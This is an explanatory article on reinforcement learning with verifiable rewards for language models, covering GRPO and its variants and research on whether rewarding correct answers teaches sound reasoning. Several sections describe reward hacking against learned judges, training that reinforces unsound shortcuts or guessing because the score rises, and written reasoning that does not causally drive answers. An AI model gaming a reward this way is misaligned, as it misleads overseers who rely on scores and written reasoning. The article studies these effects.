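# Training on verifiable rewards: why it raises task performance and what it leaves open about understanding

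## What training on verifiable rewards is and what question it raises

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model attempts a problem several times, a second program checks each attempt, and the training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This only works where a program can do the checking, which mostly means mathematics, computer code and formal logic. The method has raised scores on these problems a great deal since 2024. Researchers disagree about what the higher scores mean, and in particular about whether a model that gets the answers right understands what it is doing.

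### Language models and chains of thought

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a unit of text, such as a short word, part of a longer word, a digit or a comma. To produce an answer, the computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result, repeating this for each token in the answer.

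The probabilities first come from pretraining. Developers run the network over an enormous amount of text and, at each position, adjust the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. One 2025 model, MiMo-V2-Flash, was pretrained on 27 trillion tokens, according to Nathan Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models. To predict so much text well, a network has to pick up a lot of what the text contains, including facts, grammar, programming languages and some mathematics.

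The base model is the language model before this reinforcement learning begins. It often comes straight from pretraining, though some developers tune it in other ways first.

Most models relevant to RLVR write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. For example, when asked for the sum of the prime numbers below 20, such a model lists the primes, adds them one at a time and then gives the total. The written steps help because each new token depends on all the text before it, so the model can use a written subtotal in the next addition. A longer chain also lets the model do more computation on the problem. On hard questions, the chain can be thousands of tokens long.

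### Reward from people and reward from a check

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and is trained to favour actions that led to higher rewards, without being shown the right action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. For a chess program, an action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one. For a language model, an action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the possible tokens. Training the policy therefore changes the same parameters that pretraining set. The reward usually comes once, after the whole answer is finished.

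In earlier work on chatbots, the reward came from human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, observed that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers and then ranked the model's own answers from best to worst. People could not rank every answer that reinforcement learning generates, so the OpenAI team trained a second network, a reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. They then trained the language model to maximise the reward model's score. The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

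The learned judge, or reward model, is the weak point because it only approximates the preferences it was trained on. A policy under heavy training can drift towards answers that score well without being good. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what it was meant to measure. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its first widely known reasoning model, says the company avoided learned judges for mathematics, code and logic partly because it had seen reward hacking with such judges in large training runs.

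RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks an output and returns the reward.

- **Mathematics.** Lambert's example is the sum of primes just mentioned. The model must put its final answer in a marked box, a few lines of code extract it, and the verifier compares it with the known answer, 77. A match earns 1. Anything else earns 0.
- **Code.** The model has to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The verifier runs the function and tests whether it returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. In the common setup the reward is 1 only if every test passes, although some developers give partial credit.
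- **Formal proof.** The task is to prove, say, that the sum of two even numbers is even. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, which is strict enough for a computer to follow: if m = 2a and n = 2b, then m + n = 2(a + b). The proof checker accepts the proof only if every line follows by a permitted rule.

Only the mathematics example needs an answer key. Many different programs compute Fibonacci numbers, and any of them that gives the right outputs will pass the tests. This is why the rewards are called "verifiable". Lambert recalls that the group that named the method first meant to call it reinforcement learning with *ground truth* rewards, a name that fits a sum with one right answer better than it fits a program or a proof.

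An automatic check takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and doesn't require a network to learn it from examples. But a correct answer is still a stand-in for good mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded the final answer and placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning that led to it. *RL from Verifiable Rewards*, a set of university lecture notes, therefore seems to go too far in saying that the method "eliminates the proxy problem entirely", where the proxy is the reward model that stands in for real quality.

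No program can mark an essay or a piece of advice the way it marks a sum, so developers combine verifiable rewards with rewards based on human preference. DeepSeek trained R1 with verifiers on reasoning problems and with reward models on general requests. It added the preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. "Human preference" is a loose term here, since another DeepSeek language model made the helpfulness judgments used to train one of those reward models.

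### From a research idea to a standard stage of training

Lambert traces the idea behind RLVR to work from 2022 and 2023, such as STaR (the "self-taught reasoner"), which used known correct answers to encourage useful chains of thought. In September 2024 OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which the company had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought productively. Two months later Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave RLVR its name in *Tülu 3*. They used a reward of 10 for a verifiably correct output and 0 otherwise, on some 30,000 prompts, about half mathematics problems and half instructions with checkable conditions. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, with a detailed description of its training algorithm, GRPO, and parameters that anyone could download. By the end of that year the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was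 calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted. By September 2026 reinforcement learning was routine enough for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to state in a single sentence that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through it.

That sentence is also nearly all the card contains on the subject. Its section on data and training is three short paragraphs long and doesn't explain which tasks OpenAI used, how it checked them or how long the training ran. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 also mentions "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" without describing the method. Even at the start, when OpenAI announced o1, it reported the results but not what it had rewarded, so the usual description of o1 as an RLVR model is a well-informed inference.

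Disclosure is not improving either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop may come from new indicators and newly included companies. Training data and computing power were among the areas where companies disclosed least. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* site places DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta in the bottom half of the ranking, even though all three publish their models' parameters. Outside researchers can therefore study RLVR closely only on open models, and their findings may not carry over to the strongest closed ones.

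### Three questions about a higher score

A report that RLVR "works" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it are often answering different questions.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raises scores on tasks like the ones in training, sometimes by a lot. The clearest early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from its base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. During training, its average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a number. OpenAI reported a similar difference on the same competition, 74% for o1 against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o, but these are two different products, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap reinforcement learning produced. Gains can also be modest. In the largest Tülu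 3 model, which had already gone through other tuning, RLVR raised the score on a standard mathematics benchmark from 59.9 to 67.3.

A higher average score does not show whether the model can now do things it could not do before. If a base model scores 20% on a test of ten problems and the trained model scores 80%, the base model may have solved each problem in two attempts out of ten, and the trained model in eight out of ten. In that case, training has made the model far more reliable but has not added any problems it can solve. Alternatively, the base model may have always solved the same two problems and never the rest, while the trained model always solves those two and six more. DeepSeek's report describes new reasoning patterns emerging in training, which is closer to the second case. Lambert writes of behaviours that worked "sparingly" in the base model and became robust, which is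 closer to the first.

*Does the model understand what it is doing?* Two pupils can give the same answers on a test when only one of them understands the material. Suppose a girl and a boy hand in identical papers on dividing by fractions, each with 19 of 20 questions right. The girl has learned to turn the second fraction upside down and multiply, so she correctly works out that 6 ÷ ½ is 12. But when the teacher asks how many half-litre glasses she can fill from a six-litre jug, she says three, because she doesn't know that 6 ÷ ½ means the number of halves in six. The boy answers the jug question correctly at once and can explain why the rule works.

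The mark shows that neither pupil was guessing, and a teacher could sensibly bet that a child with 19 understands more than a child with 4. But it can't tell these two pupils apart, because the test didn't measure the difference between them. One fair reply is that the jug question is itself a test question, and that a longer and more varied test would have caught the girl out. Whether enough such questions could settle whether a pupil understands depends on what "understanding" means, which is contested. Some people use the word for reliable behaviour over a wide range of cases, others for an internal model of the subject, the ability to explain, or conscious grasp.

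The pupil's case would resemble RLVR if she had practised on thousands of these sums, her teacher had marked only the final answers, and she had kept whatever habits earned a tick. Those habits might include understanding what division is, or they might consist only of the upside-down rule. She would get the same ticks and the same 19 out of 20 either way.

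## How a right-or-wrong reward changes a language model

A verifier returns one number for a whole answer, regardless of its length. Training uses that number to make small changes to billions of parameters, repeating a short cycle thousands of times.

### One training step

Take the sum of the primes below 20 again, where the right answer is 77.

1. The training program draws a problem from a fixed collection. In practice it draws a batch of problems at once.
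2. The model writes a group of attempts at the problem, say eight. Each token is a random draw from the model's probabilities, so the attempts differ. Suppose that two reach 77, four wrongly count 1 as a prime and reach 78, and two leave out the 2 and reach 75.
3. The verifier gives the two attempts that reach 77 a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.
4. The program computes each attempt's advantage, which is how much better it scored than the average of the group.
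5. The program changes the parameters so that the tokens in the two correct attempts become slightly more probable and the tokens in the six wrong ones slightly less.

The next step starts from the changed model. No one ever gives the model a worked solution or tells it that 1 is not a prime. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report training DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

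### From a reward to a direction of change

Training tries to raise the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[R(q, o)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, q for a problem, o for an attempt (the output) and R for the reward. E is the average over the problems in the collection and the attempts the model might write. With rewards of 1 and 0, J is the chance that the model gets a randomly drawn training problem right.

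To raise J, the program needs its gradient, a list of how fast J would rise if each parameter went up a little. The verifier can't supply one, because its output is only ever 1 or 0, and a tiny change in a parameter does not turn a 78 into a 77.9. But the probability of writing each attempt does change smoothly. For a single problem, J is the sum, over every possible attempt, of the attempt's probability π(o) times its reward. The rewards are fixed, so only the probabilities move:

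∇J = Σ R(o) ∇π(o)

Nobody can go through every possible attempt. But ∇π(o) equals π(o) ∇log π(o), and this turns the sum into an average over attempts that the model itself writes:

∇J = E[R(o) ∇log π(o)]

A handful of sampled attempts is enough to estimate the policy gradient. For each attempt, the program computes the change in parameters that would make it more probable, then moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the reward. The log-probability of an attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which the network already produces.

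As written, the formula raises the probability of correct attempts and makes no use of wrong ones, since their reward is 0. It also gives very noisy estimates. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline b from the reward and use R − b. This reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update, provided b does not depend on the attempt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. The extra term averages to zero because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1 and so cannot all rise together.

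A natural baseline is the model's average score on the problem. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, a success counts for only +0.1, while a failure counts for −0.9.

### GRPO's advantage

Algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual choice for chatbots before RLVR, trains a second network, called a value model, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) objects that the value model is typically about as large as the language model, so training it takes a lot of memory and compute. The final reward is also hard to predict from a partial answer because, as *DeepSeek-R1* notes, a model that revises its reasoning may later contradict what it wrote first.

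Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in that 2024 work, does without the value model. It uses the average reward of the group as the baseline and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the example, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation measures how far the rewards spread around that mean. Two attempts lie 0.75 above it and six lie 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The same calculation gives the following values for other groups of eight.

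| Correct attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if a correct attempt begins by listing 1 as a prime and then takes it back, the update reinforces the mistake along with the correction. These errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) helps explain how. It proves that, for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update on a problem is the average push from the correct attempts minus the average push from the wrong ones, multiplied by the group's standard deviation.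 The pushes on an opening that all eight attempts share therefore cancel out. Counting 1 as a prime becomes less probable, because it happens in four of the six wrong attempts and in neither of the correct ones.

DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on a set of competition mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one of its settings at the default value, but came close once the team tuned that setting. GRPO is therefore appealing mostly because it needs fewer computing resources and less tuning.

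### Problems that are too hard or too easy

If all eight attempts are wrong, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0 and the parameters do not change. If all eight are right, every advantage is also 0 and the parameters again stay the same. In both cases, the computing time used to generate eight long answers is wasted.

Suppose the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is 0.999 to the power of 8, or 99.2%, so the program would have to run about 125 groups on average to get one that contains a success and changes the model. Very easy problems are also wasteful. If the model succeeds 99% of the time, all eight attempts are correct in about 92% of groups, and those groups don't change the model either.

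If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts is all right or all wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous and so produce no update. They also calculated how many attempts a problem needs for its group to give 95% of the signal from a very large group. A problem that the model solves half the time needs 11 attempts, and one that it solves 5% of the time needs 69.

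The difficulty of the problems therefore has to match the model's ability, and the ability changes during training. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, in *DAPO* (2025), saw the share of problems with only correct attempts keep rising as training went on, which left fewer and fewer useful problems in each batch. Their remedy, dynamic sampling, throws out the unanimous groups and draws new problems until the batch is full. (A program that learns a game by playing against itself hardly has this trouble, since its opponent improves along with it.)

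*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that DAPO's dynamic sampling makes the same number of attempts at every problem, so it nearly always discards the hard ones and trains on a narrow range of medium difficulty. It proposes adapting the number of attempts to each problem so that hard ones also yield a signal. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's sampling and increases the advantage of the rare correct attempts on hard problems.

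Neither change helps with a problem that the model never solves. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to break such problems into simpler sub-questions. The second model was rewarded if at least one attempt using its sub-questions was correct. Models given these hints solved more problems, which suggests that they already had the necessary knowledge but had failed to combine it.

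A unanimous group can also do harm if the reward has more than one part. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but one earns a bonus of 0.1 for neat formatting. The mean is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so the neat wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65. A lone correct answer would get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a large reward and a small one. *EFRame* (2025) describes this effect, with wrong answers gaining because they are shorter, and recommends plain right-or-wrong rewards where possible.

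### Keeping each update small

Writing the attempts takes a long time, so training programs usually make several updates from each batch. The DAPO team made 16. After the first update, the model in training differs slightly from the one that wrote the attempts, so the gradient estimate gets worse.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) dealt with this by clipping, which GRPO took over. For each token, the program computes the ratio r between its probability now and its probability when the model wrote the attempt. It then maximises

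min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" replaces any r outside the range with the nearest end of it. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token in a correct attempt brings no further gain once its probability is 20% above the old value. A token in a wrong attempt brings none once its probability is 20% below.

The DAPO team noticed that this limit affects rare and common tokens differently. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which doesn't constrain it because a probability can't exceed 1. Common tokens therefore become nearly certain, while rare ones, which might begin a different approach to the problem, stay rare. In the team's early runs, the attempts at some problems became almost identical. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. If a token rose by the full allowance in ten consecutive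 batches, its probability would go from 0.01 to about 0.06 under the old limit and to about 0.12 under the new one.

ε has no agreed value. Guo and colleagues set it to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, so clipping affected only tokens that had become more than eleven times as probable. They warn that a low value discards the training signal from many tokens and that a high one can make training unstable.

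Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. DeepSeek set β to 0.04 in 2024 and to 0.001 for R1-Zero. For R1-Zero, it also replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without keeping the model close to its starting point.

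Liu and colleagues drop the penalty. When the reward comes from a learned model, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text which that model scores accurately. A rule-based verifier stays accurate when the policy's style changes, at least if its rules are sound, and dropping the penalty saves the memory that the reference model would take up. The DAPO team also drop it, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from where it began.

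### What Dr. GRPO and DAPO change

Liu and colleagues found two divisions in GRPO that do not follow from the policy gradient. One is by the length of the attempt. The 2024 version of GRPO averages over the tokens in each attempt, so a wrong attempt with an advantage of −0.58 receives a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long and 0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. This favours longer answers when the model is wrong and shorter ones when it is right. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the same bias and traces much of it to training on wrong attempts, since a variant that learned from both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one that learned only from right ones.

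GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), removes both divisions. In the running example, its advantages are +0.75 and −0.25.

The case against dividing by the standard deviation is weaker than the case against dividing by length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes very easy and very hard problems as getting larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true only of the one answer that differs from the rest of its group. In a group with one success and seven failures, the success gets an advantage of +2.65, but each failure gets only −0.38. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the whole update from such a group is 66% as large as the update from an even split under GRPO, and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. Evenly split problems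 change the model most under both methods, and GRPO only narrows the gap. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO kept improving on the hardest ones where Dr. GRPO stalled. It therefore seems too quick to call the extra weight an error, since a developer who cares most about hard problems may want it.

DAPO keeps the division by the standard deviation but weights all tokens in a group equally. It also changes the treatment of answers that hit the length limit. The usual practice was to cut them off and penalise them, even if the reasoning up to that point was sound.

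| | PPO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | prediction of a value model | group mean | group mean | group mean |
| Divides by the group's standard deviation | no | yes | no | yes |
| Weight of a token in a long answer | same as any other, but lower in much common software | lower | same | same |
| Unanimous groups | no groups | no update | no update | replaced with new problems |
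| Penalty for drift | usual | usual | none | none |

These details affect scores considerably. With plain GRPO, the DAPO team got a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to only 30% on the 2024 AIME. The score rose to 36% when the team ignored cut-off answers, 38% with the higher clipping limit, 41% with a gradual penalty for answers near the length limit, 42% with equal token weights, and 50% with dynamic sampling. The team added each change on top of the earlier ones, so the figures do not measure what each would do alone.

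### Why it works so well where it works

Guo and colleagues attribute the success of their training to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. The verifier matters because one mark for thousands of tokens carries very little information, so the method relies on millions of attempts. That many attempts are practical only because each check takes almost no computation, and they help only if the marks are nearly always right.

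It also matters that the model writes the attempts itself. A person's worked solution shows one good route, but not where this particular model goes wrong. DeepSeekMath tested a related point by fine-tuning two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers. One version used answers the model had written before this training began, and the other used fresh answers generated as the model changed. The two performed about equally at first. Later the version with fresh answers did clearly better, since by then the model's current answers had become quite different from its old ones.

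Reinforcement learning can improve a model only if the model sometimes answers correctly, and pretraining gives it that ability. A program that wrote random tokens would never solve a competition problem, so there would be nothing to reinforce. Lambert notes several signs that this training became workable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards. Liu and colleagues gave six base models 500 competition problems, with eight attempts at each, and every model succeeded often enough to give the training a signal. They also found that reinforcement learning barely improved Llama-3.2-3B, a model weak at mathematics, but improved it much more after further pretraining on mathematical text.

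This dependence on the base model makes the size of a gain hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 33.1% when they gave it only the question and 7.9% when they added DeepSeek's instructions, which were unlike its pretraining text. With suitable training problems, reinforcement learning raised the average to about 40% from either start. The gain is therefore about 32 points or 7, depending on the starting score, and most of the larger gain comes from undoing the harm caused by the instructions. The DeepSeekMath team likewise found that training made the model's most common answer right more often without raising pass@k (the share of problems with at least one success in k attempts). That result is part of a continuing dispute over whether RLVR adds new abilities.

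### Why the reasoning grows longer

During training, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although length was not part of the reward. This is probably because writing out steps gives the model more computation. If attempts that check a result or try a second method are right more often, they get positive advantages more often, and training makes these behaviors more common. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and answer length and scores both jumped.

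DeepSeek also reported an "aha moment", when the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often as it went back over its reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that the base model behind R1-Zero already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers with such passages were not necessarily more accurate than those without.

Some of the lengthening can also come from GRPO penalizing long wrong answers too lightly. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under both, answers got longer while rewards were rising. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the gains had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited this growth and left wrong answers much shorter on the test problems. Longer reasoning therefore seems to help up to a point, and a faulty formula can lengthen it well beyond that point. It is hard to tell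 how much this applies to R1-Zero, because the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* lacks the division by length that the 2024 version contains.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results

R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME at the end of training, according to the peer-reviewed paper by Guo and colleagues, published in *Nature* in September 2025. The first version of the paper, from January 2025, gives 71.0%. Both versions give 86.7% when the model attempts each problem many times and its most common answer is scored. The average human entrant scored far lower.

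R1-Zero scored 95.9% on a set of 500 easier competition problems, and its rating on the programming site Codeforces was higher than those of about 80% of human participants. It was less good as a product because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it scored only 46.6% on a test of following instructions.

To fix this, DeepSeek started again from the base model and first fine-tuned it on thousands of readable, conversational examples of reasoning. The score for following instructions rose to 71.7%, but the AIME score was only 59.0%, which Guo and colleagues attributed to the small number of examples. A round of reinforcement learning raised the AIME score to 74.0%, and after further stages the finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%.

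These scores were remarkable in early 2025. By late 2026, contests at this level have become too easy to tell the leading models apart, and developers test them on much harder mathematics.

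## What the reward checks and what it cannot see

A pupil simplifying 16/64 may cross out both 6s and write 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid, since it also turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. There are 360 fractions below 1 with the same pattern (two digits over two digits, no zeros, and the second digit on top equal to the first digit below). Crossing out the shared digit gives the right value for only four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

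If a language model in training simplified 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, a verifier that compares final answers would return a reward of 1, just as it would for dividing top and bottom by 16. GRPO would then make crossing out the sixes more probable. Other problems can distinguish the two methods, because crossing out the twos in 12/24 gives 1/4 instead of 1/2 and earns 0. Whether training gets rid of the bad method therefore depends on how often it gives the right answer across all the training problems.

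### Why rewarding answers can still favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this into a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They count a chain of thought as sound if it is logically accurate and complete, but the verifier checks only the final answer. Suppose attempts with sound reasoning are more likely to reach the right answer than attempts with unsound reasoning, and the group of attempts is large and contains both right and wrong answers. According to the theorem, sound attempts then have a positive advantage on average and unsound attempts a negative one.

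The proof is short. The mean reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. Subtracting it from what each kind of attempt earns, and dividing by the standard deviation σ, gives

average advantage of sound attempts = (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

average advantage of unsound attempts = −p(α − β) / σ

so the signs depend only on whether α is greater than β. Suppose that a model makes 100 attempts at a problem, that 20 of them reason soundly, and that α = 0.9 and β = 0.1. Then σ = √(0.26 × 0.74) = 0.439.

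| Reasoning | Attempts | Right answers | Mean reward | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | +1.46 |
| Unsound | 80 | 8 | 0.10 | −0.36 |
| All | 100 | 26 | 0.26 | 0 |

Training favours sound reasoning even though it starts as a small minority of attempts and nobody reads it. But eight unsound attempts also reached the right answer. Each has an advantage of +1.69, the same as each sound success, so training reinforces it just as strongly. The average advantage of the unsound attempts is negative only because the other 72 failed, so training would strongly reinforce an unsound method that seldom failed.

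For example, suppose that working out a counting problem in full takes so many steps that the model makes a mistake in four attempts out of ten, while guessing the pattern from the first few cases gives the right answer in eight out of ten. Then α = 0.6 and β = 0.8. With 20% of attempts sound, the mean reward is 0.76, the average advantage of working the problem out is −0.37, and that of guessing is +0.09. Training therefore moves the model towards guessing, which raises its score from 76% towards 80%, so someone watching only the score would see an improvement.

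Wen and colleagues assume that pretraining keeps α above β, since a model that has learned from a lot of text should reach right answers more often when its reasoning is good than when it is bad. They accept that this can fail. In the first version of their paper (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), they write that biases from pretraining may happen to give right answers, and that training could then reinforce those biases.

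The proof also doesn't depend on what "sound" means. It works for any property that correlates with right answers. The 2025 version substitutes "long" and "short" for "correct" and "incorrect" to explain why chains of thought grow during training. RLVR favours whatever tends to come before a right answer, including sound reasoning to the extent that it does. So that version's conclusion that RLVR is "uniquely structured to incentivize logical integrity" seems too strong.

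How well a correct answer indicates sound reasoning depends on the task. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a model familiar with such problems can sometimes get it right with a poor argument. Wen and colleagues consider guessing much less of a problem in programming, where the verifier runs the code and a model is unlikely to guess a whole working program.

### How much unsound reasoning remains

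Measuring soundness requires reading the reasoning, and there is far too much for people to read, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the judge. It judged each chain of reasoning several times, and they compared the results when at least one verdict, a majority or all of them had to be "correct". They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand. To see how soundness changes during training, they repeated the DAPO recipe on the base model Qwen2.5-32B with about 17,000 mathematics problems. The run took more than two weeks on 32 processors and reached about 44% on the 2024 AIME, below the DAPO team's 50%.

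The theorem's prediction held up at first. Among attempts with the right answer, the share with sound reasoning rose from the earliest steps, on easy and hard problems alike. In another test, which did not depend on the judge, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned models on chains of thought from different stages of training and measured how well those models then did on new problems. Chains from after RLVR were better teaching material. (They also argue that training extends the range of problems a model can solve, which is a separate dispute.)

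But according to the 2025 version, a substantial fraction of the answers still rested on flawed reasoning after 180 steps, even though success rates on the easier training problems had clustered near 100% and the model appeared to have mastered them. After 400 steps, the median share of correct answers with sound reasoning was about 0.7.

At that point the reward can't improve the reasoning any further, because a group in which every answer is right leaves the parameters unchanged, however bad some of the reasoning is. The same limit appears in the theorem through β, the share of unsound attempts that still reach the right answer. Suppose the model gets 99% of its attempts at a problem right and 70% of those are sound. Then 29.7% of all attempts are unsound but right, and at most 1% are unsound and wrong, so β is at least 96%. Wen and colleagues expected β to fall during training, which would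 widen the gap between sound and unsound reasoning. On problems like this one, β must have ended up close to 1, and the gap has nearly closed.

The 0.7 doesn't prove that three in ten answers came from errors as basic as crossing out sixes. A chain counts as unsound even if it only skips a step the model could easily have filled in, and the judge makes mistakes in both directions. Still, the model's score was near 100% while its soundness rate was near 70%, and the training could respond only to the score.

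### Whether the written reasoning does any work

A chain of thought can also be sound without affecting the model's answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

- **Causal importance of reasoning.** The researchers cut the chain off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and see how probable its eventual answer is at that point. They compare this with the answer's probability after the full chain and average the difference over all the cuts. If the model is as sure of its answer before it writes anything as it is at the end, the measure is 0. If the answer becomes likely only near the end, the measure is high.
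- **Sufficiency of reasoning.** The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the chain and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 if it doesn't. A chain that amounts to "carry out the operations in order and read off the result" will usually score 0, since without the question there is nothing to carry out.

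Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. "Write 16/64 and cross out the sixes" could score well on both.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. Their main results come from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles. They chose tasks the model could already do some of the time. RLVR improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks causal importance ended below 0.1, which means the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to write. Tasks that started with low values rarely improved.

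The results depended heavily on the task. In geometry, training produced chains with actual slopes, line equations and a final intersection, and both measures went up. In a task that requires a series of operations on a grid of numbers, accuracy rose while the chains shrank to vague plans with no intermediate grids.

The most persuasive evidence comes from a second round of training in which the model had to answer without a chain of thought. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the written reasoning was dispensable, since the model that answered directly finished about 5 percentage points ahead on average. On the other tasks, the model that wrote out its reasoning finished 18 points ahead.

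Both measures reliably rose on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, but sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to train the model on examples of good reasoning before RLVR. They picked eight tasks on which both measures were close to zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, explain solutions as if to a student. They then fine-tuned the smaller model on the explanations, without the final answers, and ran RLVR as before.

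| Explanations shown before RLVR | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without explanations and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of explanations. The model could evidently learn to reason usefully about these tasks, but the reward for right answers had not been enough to teach it to do so.

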